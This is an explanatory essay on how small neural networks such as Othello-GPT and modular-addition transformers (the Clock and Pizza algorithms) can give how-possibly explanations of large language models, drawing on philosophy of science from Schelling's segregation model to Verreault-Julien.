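# How-possibly and how-actually explanations from small neural networks

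## Small networks, large models and two kinds of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, by identifying which internal parts are involved and in what order they act. The networks people most want to understand are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but these are also among the hardest to analyze. Researchers have therefore done much of the detailed work on networks small enough to study completely, usually trained on one narrow task. In one well-known case, they found that a small network adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, by turning them into rotations and combining the rotations. In another, they showed how a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

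Suppose researchers know exactly how the small network adds. They have learned one way that a language model many orders of magnitude larger could add, but not yet how it actually does. Philosophers of science have thought for some time about the difference between showing how something could work and showing how it does.

### What an explanation commits one to

Every explanation has an explanandum, which is the thing to be explained, and an explanans, which explains it. If the explanandum is that a language model adds numbers correctly, a suitable explanans would be a mechanism inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains the phenomenon.

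Many true statements about a model don't explain what it does. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular case. Saying that the model "predicts the next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one) or "multiplies matrices" only redescribes its behaviour.

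A how-actually explanation is a claim that p because q, while a how-possibly explanation is only a claim that it is possible that p because q. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish the two by their explanans, q, which must be true or approximately true in a how-actually explanation but refers to merely possible causes or mechanisms in a how-possibly one. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, also distinguishes the actual from the possible, and treats models as evidence for both kinds of claim.

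### Schelling's checkerboard

The stock example is the economist Thomas Schelling's toy model of racial segregation. A toy model is a very simple and strongly idealised model of a phenomenon. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 208 squares and left the remaining squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. In his main run, if fewer than half of a counter's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half are. Each move can leave other counters below that threshold, so they move too, and this continues until no counter has to move.

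At the start, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars. On one of the settled boards, these figures had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no unlike neighbour had gone from 13 to 54. The rule doesn't require this clustering, since a regular alternating pattern would also have satisfied it for every counter.

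Reutlinger and colleagues describe a version with a lower threshold, in which an agent moves when fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. The agents end up segregated even though they may prefer to live in a mixed city. This result refutes the claim that segregation must come from strong prejudice, since a single counterexample is enough.

A 30% threshold produces less segregation than its fame suggests, though. Schelling himself found the segregation "slight" when there were equal numbers of two kinds of counter and each counter needed about one-third of its neighbours to be like it. Counters then had fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with four or more when they needed half. Most of the rise came between thresholds of about 35% and 50%. (A minority outnumbered two to one does separate markedly at one-third.) *A Critical Review of Schelling's Urban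 Segregation Model* argues that segregation is only as strong as the demands that produce it, and that we cannot conclude in general that large ghettos grow from innocent decisions. This is a fair correction to the popular moral, but the modest claim still holds, because a person who insists on not being outnumbered can still be happy in an evenly mixed neighbourhood.

None of this explains why Chicago is segregated. Every agent in the model knows the colour of all its neighbours and can move whenever it is dissatisfied. Income and education make no difference, and the agents start from a random distribution, unlike the inhabitants of Chicago. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he said explicitly that he was not claiming either was less powerful than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, praises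 the model highly but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American segregation. The model's lack of realism doesn't justify that conclusion, since an idealised model may still have identified a real cause. Reutlinger and colleagues more cautiously hold that neither the model nor the available evidence settles whether it has identified the factors actually at work.

Schelling's own paper contains a further obstacle. He also tried a rule on which each counter wants three neighbours of its own kind and is indifferent to the other kind. The settled board looked much like the earlier one. Just over 75% of neighbours were alike, and 38% of the counters had no unlike neighbour, against roughly 40% before. Someone who saw only the two finished boards would struggle to tell which rule had produced which. Schelling concluded that one usually can't infer individual motives from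 the aggregate pattern.

Later work supports him on a larger scale. Anttila-Hughes and Jamison (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, compared 54 variants of the rules by their phase diagrams, which chart the large-scale outcome at each setting, and found only three classes. This strengthens the claim of possibility, since it doesn't depend on one peculiar rule, but it also makes it harder to infer the rule from the result. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, recommend treating a model like Schelling's as one entry on a menu of possible explanations. That seems right, and researchers still have to find out which explanation is true of segregation in Chicago.

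### What there is to find inside a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in steps, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and adds the results, usually applies a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input are called activations, and they change with every input.

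Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which handle text token by token. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. As Millière and Buckner describe it, this list travels through the layers as a stream, with one stream for each position in the text, and each layer reads from the streams and writes its results back into them. Attention heads move information between positions, so the stream for a late word can include information about an early one. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. At the end the network converts the final list into a score for every token that might come next.

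A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a word being a plural noun or a passage being in French. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for the property and for whatever inside the network represents it. Here it means the property. Networks often represent a feature as a direction. If a layer has a thousand activations, we can picture any particular set of them as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the working hypothesis is that moving the point along a certain line corresponds to more or less of the feature. This hypothesis makes a network far easier to study, but Millière and Buckner note that a network may also encode information in less convenient ways.

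A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. Millière and Buckner's example is the induction head circuit, which appears even in very small transformers. When a text begins "the cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "the cat", the circuit works in two steps. An attention head in an early layer records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer then attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token, "cat". That position holds "sat", so the head raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The same steps work for any repeated sequence, including ones that never occurred in training.

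Circuits are harder to find because features often share parts of the network. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which causes some interference between the features. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, hoping that each direction will match one feature.

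### Removing parts and copying activations

Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe, which is a separate classifier trained to read a property off the activations, may succeed even when that property plays no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

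Researchers intervene by changing part of the network's internal state and observing what happens to its output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component. If the network then fails at a task it could do before, the component mattered. Ablation is imprecise where features overlap, because disabling one neuron disturbs everything that neuron helped represent.

Activation patching is a finer-grained method. Researchers run the network on "The capital of France is", which yields "Paris", and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the France prompt. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. Researchers can repeat this for each component to map which parts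 of the network a behaviour depends on.

### One study, two things to explain

Even Schelling's checkerboard has a how-actually explanation. The counters separated because of the rule he gave them, and no one confuses that with an explanation of segregation in Chicago.

With neural networks the confusion comes more easily. Nobody writes the network's rule down beforehand; training produces it, and discovering it can take months of hard work. When the work succeeds, it yields a how-actually explanation, often a very good one, of why the small network behaves as it does. The same study may also support a claim about a target model, the large language model that people cared about in the first place. That claim is how-possibly until someone produces evidence about the target model itself. (Reutlinger and colleagues drew their examples from physics, ecology and the social sciences, and the extension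 to neural networks is not theirs.)

Othello-GPT shows how the two differ. It is a small transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to propose legal moves with high accuracy. The explanandum is that accuracy, and the proposed explanans is that the network keeps an internal record of the board. Millière and Buckner recount how the evidence built up. The first team could read the state of the board from the activations, and when they altered the activations to fit a different board, the proposed moves changed to match. They thought the encoding was complicated. A second team then found that it was simple, with directions in activation space representing the state of each square, if squares were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

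The second study explained Othello-GPT clearly better than the first, but it did little to settle whether a language model keeps a comparable internal record of the world its text describes. Millière and Buckner call that "a challenging question" and name two conditions that would presumably have to hold: the training text must contain enough information to build such a record, and the pressure to predict the next token must be strong enough to make building it worthwhile. Neither is guaranteed, and in 2024 they saw only limited evidence that most language models met them. Further work on Othello-GPT can't supply that evidence, because both conditions concern the training of other networks.

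The case of addition has the same structure. "This small network gives correct sums" and "this large language model gives correct sums" are two different explananda, though they look like one. The networks may differ in architectural details, training objective, data and size, and any of these differences could lead training to a different mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite as common ground in the field that a task usually has many possible solutions, so success at the task doesn't reveal how a model achieves it. A large model that adds correctly might combine rotations, carry digits as schoolchildren do, use memorised sums, or mix several methods. Each of these rival mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, just as Schelling's two rules produced much the same board.

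The small network has one advantage over the checkerboard, which is that it more closely resembles the system it is meant to explain. Counters with thresholds are very different from residents of Chicago, but a small transformer is built from the same kinds of parts as a large one and trained by broadly similar methods. A mechanism that training has produced once in such a system is therefore more worth investigating than one somebody merely thought up. It also gives researchers particular directions to look for in the large model, and particular components whose removal should make its arithmetic worse, though they still have to check whether the large model has them.

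## What a how-possibly explanation claims

On Verreault-Julien's account, "This language model might add by combining rotations" is a claim that can be false, even though it sounds like a hedge. People can have good or bad evidence for it.

In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding With Models*, Verreault-Julien (2019) writes a how-possibly explanation as "◇(p because q)", where p is still the explanandum, q is the explanans, and the diamond means "it is possible that". Without the diamond, the formula is a how-actually explanation. "Because" stands for whatever relation one thinks explanations depend on, for instance that q causes p, or that q is a law of nature that covers p. Where more detail helps, he divides the explanans into a generalisation, which keeps the letter q, and the particular conditions, c. For addition, q might be "a network that combines rotations in a certain way gives correct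 sums", and c might be "this network combines rotations in that way". People who study small networks learn a great deal about q, but the gaps in their knowledge of a large model mostly concern c.

The diamond covers the whole explanation because the part in doubt differs from case to case. Before Schelling, people knew that cities were segregated but doubted that mild preferences could be the cause. In other cases, scientists know that p and q are both true but have never established that one could explain the other.

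"Possible" can also mean several things. The laws of nature allow a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, even if none exists. They rule out a uranium sphere of that size, because a chain reaction would start before it grew that large. Both spheres are logically possible, so we usually learn little from knowing that something is merely logically possible. Whichever sense a claim uses, p and q must both be possible in that sense. Verreault-Julien's example is the creationist story that a great flood produced the Grand Canyon. Such a flood could not have caused the canyon, so even the claim that the flood possibly explains it is false.

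If a how-actually explanation is true, the matching how-possibly explanation is also true, since whatever is the case is possible. The reverse doesn't hold, because "◇(p because q)" can be true even if neither p nor q ever happened.

### Dray, Hempel, Brandon and Forber

An explanation can fail in its form or in its fit with the world. In Carl Hempel's model, an explanation must have the form of a deductive argument, with a law among its premises and the explanandum as its conclusion. To fit the world, its premises and conclusion must also be true. An argument can meet either condition without meeting the other. Philosophers disagreed for decades about whether how-possibly explanations differ from ordinary ones in form, in fit or in both.

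William Dray argued in 1957 that the two kinds of explanation differ in form. Sometimes we ask how something could have happened because what we know seems to rule it out. For example, we might ask how a burglar got in when the door was locked and undamaged. A good answer only has to remove the reason for thinking that the burglary couldn't have happened. "He had a key" does that, without showing that the burglary was bound to happen. Dray required the answer to name a condition that the event needed and that was actually met. If the burglar had no key after all, Dray would call the answer only a "possible explanation how-possibly".

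Requiring a necessary condition is too strict. The burglar didn't need a key, since he might have picked the lock or come through a window, but a key would still explain how he could have got in. Verreault-Julien objects on similar grounds that a sufficient condition is often enough, and that necessary conditions are very hard to establish.

Hempel denied that how-possibly explanations were a separate kind of explanation. He thought "how possibly?" only reflected what a particular questioner needed to hear. He did distinguish true explanations from potential ones, which have the right form but need not be true, and later writers have often used Dray's phrase for Hempel's idea. But potential explanations are too easy to construct. In Kipling's story the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!", and with a suitable law connecting the two, this could have the form of an explanation. A biologist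 who proposes that natural selection produced the hump is surely claiming more than that the proposal has the right form.

Robert Brandon (1990), writing on evolution, put how-possibly and how-actually explanations on a single scale of evidential support. A how-possibly explanation must be consistent with the known facts and show how known evolutionary mechanisms could have produced the phenomenon. Patrick Forber (2010) divided how-possibly explanations into two kinds. Global ones address whether some potential process could produce evolutionary change in an idealised population. Local ones address whether a known process could have produced an outcome observed in a real population, given what biologists know about that population.

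The table follows Verreault-Julien's reading of the four, with his own account added at the end.

| Account | Form | What must be possible | What must be actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dray | ◇p because c | p, probably in the sense that knowledge doesn't rule it out | c, a necessary condition of p |
| Hempel | p because q | The explanation, but only logically | Nothing |
| Brandon | ◇(p because q) | c and the "because", as far as anyone knows | q |
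| Forber, local | ◇(p because q) | c and the "because", causally, given knowledge of the particular case | p and q |
| Forber, global | ◇(p because q) | p, q and c, causally, given general knowledge | Nothing |
| Verreault-Julien | ◇(p because q) | p and q, in whichever sense the claim specifies | Nothing |

Forber wrote about evolution, but his division suits neural networks well. "Training can lead a network to add by combining rotations" is a global claim. "This language model might add by combining rotations" is a local one, because people can observe that the model adds and know from the small network that combining rotations would work, so the only conjecture is that this model does it that way. The local claim is harder to establish because it must be consistent with everything known about that particular model.

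People who ignore these differences can cite authors who disagree with them. Rohwer and Rice argued in 2013 that the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model of animal conflict, gives understanding without being an explanation, because it answers how-possibly questions. They cited Resnik, Forber and Reydon in support. But Forber mainly argues that how-possibly explanations are explanations in their own right, and Reydon thinks that what Forber calls global how-possibly explanations are explanations, but not how-possibly ones.

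### Evidence for a possibility

According to Verreault-Julien, how-possibly and how-actually explanations make different claims, and each has its own evidence. A how-possibly explanation can therefore have complete support and remain one. That would be impossible if it were just a how-actually explanation with little evidence so far, as Brandon's scale suggests, because complete support would have turned it into a how-actually explanation.

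Suppose a locksmith takes a lock of the same make as the one on the burgled door and opens it with a hairpin in front of the jury. The jurors then have excellent evidence that the burglar could have got in by picking the lock, but almost no evidence that he did. They may even have evidence that he used a key, and the case that he could have picked the lock would still be complete.

If the jurors had believed that nobody could pick this lock, the demonstration does make it more likely that he picked it, because it shows that something they had ruled out is possible. It still gives them no reason to think he more likely picked the lock than used the key.

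Verreault-Julien holds that models supply evidence but are not themselves explanations. What is true in a model gives us a reason to believe something about the world. An explanation, however, is a set of propositions, while a model can be a machine, such as the MONIAC, which represents an economy with flowing water.

He leaves open what makes it a reason, but one candidate is similarity. The economist Robert Sugden describes the inference like this: in the model q causes p, and in the world both p and q occur, so we have reason to believe that q causes p in the world too. In the case of addition, rotations produce correct sums in the small network, and anyone can check that the large model also gives correct sums. But we still have to find the rotations in the large model before we can make Sugden's inference. Even the claim that the large model could add by rotation depends on the two networks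 being sufficiently alike.

### The value of impossibility

It can be just as useful to learn that it is not possible that p because q, written "¬◇(p because q)". Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, but someone who models one with the actual laws of physics can find out why it would stop. Verreault-Julien counts such results as how-possibly explanations too. This stretches the name, but the reasoning is sound, because we learn from both kinds of result what could explain what.

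How much we learn from finding out that something is possible or impossible depends on what we believed before, a point Verreault-Julien takes from the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. We learn most when the finding contradicts that belief. Nobody would learn much today from a demonstration that neural networks can add, but we could learn a lot from a demonstration that training can lead a network to an unexpected method of adding.

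Ruling out a mechanism may be more useful for finding out how a large model works than showing that another is possible, because it shortens the list of candidates instead of adding to it. Suppose a proposed method needs twenty steps in sequence, each step takes up a layer, and the model has only ten layers. Then the model can't be using that method in a single pass, however well it worked in a deeper network.

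### Epistemic and objective possibility

Suppose the jury learns for certain that the burglar used a key. It is still true that he could have picked the lock, but it is no longer true that, for all they know, he did. "Could have" here expresses an objective possibility, which depends on logic, mathematics, causes or laws, regardless of what anyone knows. "For all they know" expresses an epistemic possibility, which is anything that present knowledge doesn't rule out.

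The same sentence about a network can be true on one reading and false on the other. An example is "It is possible that this network gives correct sums because it combines rotations." If researchers have taken the network apart and found that it uses a memorised table of sums, the sentence is false on the epistemic reading. It may still be true on the objective reading, because training could have led a network of the same design to use rotations. If nobody has examined the network, and so nobody can know that it lacks a part it would need to combine rotations, the sentence is true on the epistemic reading but false on the objective one.

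The distinction between epistemic and objective possibility affects what a small network can add to our knowledge of a large one. Before anyone had studied addition in small networks, nobody could rule out that a large model added by combining rotations, so the epistemic claim was already true. The small network is evidence for the objective claim, that training can produce this mechanism in networks of a certain kind. A researcher who writes that language models "may" add this way could mean either claim, but only the objective one is a discovery.

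Some philosophers distrust all talk of unrealised possibilities. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) reports John Norton's view that we may call something possible only if the evidence allows it, and that philosophers should give up possible worlds. Small networks meet this standard rather well, because the evidence that training can produce a mechanism is a network in which training produced it.

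### Models of impossible things

Raphael van Riel objected in 2015 that models can't provide how-possibly explanations, because many successful models describe things that couldn't exist. Scientists model water both as a collection of particles and as a continuous medium, and these descriptions contradict each other. If a model describes something impossible, it seems odd to say that it shows us a possibility.

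Verreault-Julien replies that the diamond applies to a claim about the world, for which the model is evidence, and not to what is true inside the model. This is compatible with van Riel's own proposal, which is to put "according to model M in context C" in front of what we learn from a model. We can't know that night falls because the sun circles the earth, since it doesn't, but we can know that night falls for this reason according to the geocentric model. A statement of this kind can still serve as evidence for a claim about what is possible in the world.

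The reply answers the objection as van Riel put it, but Verreault-Julien assumes, without showing how, that it is feasible to get from "according to the model" to "in the world". He also concedes that a model may be weaker evidence the more impossible its contents are. Knuuttila and colleagues attribute a more optimistic argument to Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff, that idealisation may do less damage when a model is about objective possibilities than when it is about an actual system.

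Van Riel's objection hardly applies to a trained small network, since the network exists and does what researchers observe it doing. The problem of translation still applies, however. Researchers usually train the network on one narrow task with clean data, so they have to show that what happened under those conditions could also happen in a model trained on a vast amount of ordinary text.

### Ignorance and the epistemic reading

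If a how-possibly explanation is valuable because our knowledge doesn't rule it out, then people who know less should have more of them. Writers on economics face a similar worry. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien note in *How-possibly explanations in economics: anything goes?* (2021) that many of these writers no longer require a model to explain something actual to have epistemic value.

Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, uses the AstraZeneca vaccine to illustrate the problem. In early 2021 some people developed unusual blood clots after an injection. A haematologist listed the vaccine's vector, an additive and the production process as possible causes and said she didn't know which was responsible. Later evidence pointed to the vector. A layperson at the time could have ruled out even less and so would have had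 a longer list of epistemic possibilities, but nobody would prefer that list.

The problem gets worse when the possible explanation comes from a deep neural network that nobody understands. One of the three ways Verreault-Julien offers to defend such explanations is functional transparency, which means knowing what algorithm a system carries out, even without knowing how its code or hardware does so. In his example, researchers measured how long people took to spot coloured targets in simulated environments, and trained a network to predict the time for all 16,777,216 colours of a standard colour space. The results suggested that tigers might be orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. He considers the network transparent enough because only the target's colour varied within each environment and the researchers checked its predictions for 25 colours against new human tests.

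The check is weaker evidence than he suggests, because accurate predictions don't show which algorithm produced them. He himself cites a classifier that accurately distinguished wolves from huskies in its test images while relying on the snow in the background. The better evidence is that only the colour varied, which left the network little else to rely on.

Another defence is to choose the right sense of "possible". Neuroscientists have proposed deep networks as candidate explanations of how the brain processes what we see. They don't fully understand these networks, but mathematicians have proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate practically any function. If a function can represent what the brain does, a network can approximate it. This establishes a mathematical possibility. Verreault-Julien grants that it doesn't show whether a given network will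 learn the function or whether the brain computes it in the same way.

The last defence is that a possible explanation may be worth pursuing before anyone can justify it. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is largely opaque to its users, but researchers used its predicted shape for one protein of the COVID-19 virus to investigate why one drug seemed to reduce production of the virus while another seemed to increase it. They proposed that the protein binds to the two drugs differently. This is sensible research practice, but the defence is of a different kind from the others, and Verreault-Julien admits that its connection to truth is more elusive.

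In all these cases scientists use a deep network to explain something else, such as a tiger's coat or a virus. In interpretability the network itself is the thing to be explained, which changes how well each defence works. Functional transparency becomes a much stronger defence, because researchers have taken the small network apart and claim to know its algorithm. The mathematical defence becomes almost useless. The theorem guarantees that some network can approximate addition but does not specify the mechanism, so it supports "◇p" but not "◇(p because q)". Whether a mechanism is worth pursuing remains a good question. None of this removes the ignorance about the large model, where many mechanisms remain epistemically possible simply because nobody has checked.

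### Whether how-possibly explanations explain

Verreault-Julien uses the financial crisis of 2007–08 to illustrate the case for reserving the word "explanation" for the how-actually kind. Someone who asks why the crisis happened and hears that bankers' greed possibly caused it still doesn't know why it happened. Van Riel accepts this restriction, since a how-possibly explanation lacks an actual "because". Calling it an explanation would also require philosophers to say what it is to explain something that isn't actual.

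One reason to count how-possibly explanations as explanations is that they seem to help people understand things, which is what explanations are for. Verreault-Julien doesn't think this settles whether they are explanations because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, people may understand something without having an explanation of it. Verreault-Julien leaves the question open and suggests finding a less confusing name if the answer is no. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2009) takes a more generous view and distinguishes three things that go by the name: showing that current knowledge doesn't exclude an event, offering a potential account of how it came about, and giving a partial account of a mechanism that could produce it and did. The partial account has the best claim to be an explanation because it is about something actual. The argument continues, and *How Could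 Models in Economics Possibly Provide ‘How-Actually’ Explanations?* (2025) says that much of the debate about economic models still revolves around how-possibly explanations.

Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation", but the question being asked matters more. Someone who asks why a particular language model answered 83 needs a fact about that model, and "it might have combined rotations" doesn't supply one. But a small network that researchers have fully worked out can show how a network could learn to add without anyone programming it to.

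## How small networks perform modular addition

Adding two whole numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The inputs and the answer all lie between 0 and p − 1, so there are only p × p possible pairs of inputs. Researchers can therefore test a network on every pair, and they already know the relevant mathematics.

The network receives each number as a separate token, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes between 3 and 5, and it is trained only to give the right token for each pair. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers in this way and then worked out from the weights how the networks add. They named the method Fourier multiplication, though later researchers call it the Clock algorithm.

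### Adding by rotation

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding b to a then means starting at a's angle and turning by b's angle. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, the final angle corresponds to a + b modulo p.

The network represents each number a by the coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. When k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. When k = 2, each number lies two places further round than the one before, so counting from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle about twice.

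To find the point for a + b, the network combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its final weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network does this at several frequencies, so the total score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest total.

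The products in the first two identities are hard to compute because a layer ordinarily multiplies activations by fixed weights, not by each other. Attention is an exception, because how strongly a head attends to a position depends on the input, and that strength multiplies whatever the head copies from there. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four attention heads multiplied sines and cosines in this way, while the other two mainly made the signal larger.

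### An example with seven numbers

When p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the ordinary sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 lies at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 lies at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The identities combine these into (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2, at 102.9 degrees. The table gives every candidate's score at each frequency, with equal weights in the sum.

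| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. This gap is enough to get the sum right, but it shrinks as p grows. At p = 113 the neighbours would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could give a wrong answer the highest score.

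A larger k still produces near misses, but at different candidates. Nanda and colleagues give the example of k = 14 with p = 113, where a candidate eight places from the correct answer scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives the correct answer 2 and that candidate about 0.01.

The wrong answers in the table all come to exactly −0.5 because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies for p = 7. If k ran from 0 to 6, the seven cosines for any wrong answer would correspond to evenly spaced points on a circle, so they would sum to zero. The cosine at k = 0 is always 1, so the other six sum to −1. Those six form equal pairs, because k and 7 − k give the same cosine, so the cosines for k = 1, 2 and 3 sum to half of −1. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. A network that uses only a few of them doesn't give every wrong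 answer the same total, but the right answer's total can still be well above the others.

### What Nanda and colleagues found in one network

The main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, streams of 128 numbers and 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. It learned addition modulo 113 from a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

They began with a Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The table that converts each token into its initial list of numbers contained significant waves at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. The sum of cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all pairs and candidates.

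They also intervened on the network and measured the effects on its loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. In the feed-forward layer, ten directions carry the sines and cosines of a + b at the five frequencies. Without those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas raised the loss by just 3% and did not affect accuracy.

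The most persuasive of these results is that removing the other frequencies improved the network's performance. If the formula only approximated some other method, removing the parts of the computation it doesn't describe should have made performance worse, but those parts seem to have been mostly noise.

Four other networks, which differed from the main one only in their random starting point, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies varied between networks; one used 40, 44 and 53. The researchers also varied p, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and learned to add correctly used some version of the method. (Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights during training.) The method fits some networks less closely than others. For a network that trained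 on 80% of the pairs and used only two frequencies, the sum of cosines explained just 64% of the variation in the scores.

### From memorising to adding

The main network first memorised the training pairs, answering them perfectly while failing on nearly all the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to near 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

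Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could track how it formed by measuring the network's performance with only the five frequencies and then without them. Memorisation lasted about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation circuit formed gradually, although performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which produced the sudden improvement. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never learned to add.

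The correct explanation of the network's answers to the training pairs therefore changed during training. After 1,400 passes, the network answered these pairs correctly because it had memorised the answers. By the end, it computed the same answers by rotation. Someone who looked only at these answers would not have noticed the change.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the transformer's attention so that every head always attended equally to both inputs. Attention could no longer multiply anything, which should have ruled out the Clock. The network still learned to add perfectly and still placed the numbers on circles.

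It found the sum by averaging. Take the points for a and b on the circle and find the point halfway between them. The coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in the large brackets is a direction at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and a negative factor puts it on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name Pizza.

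The network still has to double the half-angle, and doubling also removes the ambiguity about sides, because opposite directions differ by 180 degrees and twice that is a full turn. It can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Absolute values are easy for a network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero. The resulting score at one frequency is

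|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on a − b, so the Pizza scores the correct answer higher for some pairs than for others with the same sum. In the example with seven numbers, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both give 2, and at k = 1 the Clock gives this answer a score of 1 for either pair. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 and 5, which are neighbours on the circle, but only 0.22 for 3 and 6, which are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

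Using several frequencies helps here too. The numbers 3 and 6 lie in different places at k = 2 and k = 3, where the first factor is 0.90 and 0.62 respectively. Summed over all three frequencies, the correct answer scores 1.75 and the best wrong answer scores 0.22.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Both networks answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed tests of how they computed the answers. The Pizza adds its two inputs before doing anything else, so a small change to the representation of *a* affects a score exactly as the same change to *b* would. In the Clock, which multiplies the inputs, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. "Gradient symmetricity" measures how similar the effects of changing *a* and *b* are, with 100% meaning identical.

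The "distance irrelevance" measure is based on the extra factor in the Pizza's formula. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low value means the correct answer's score depends heavily on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks with only a few of their circles, which left Pizza networks unable to add some pairs of numbers correctly.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
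| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only six main directions (three circles) | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of all questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores here, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

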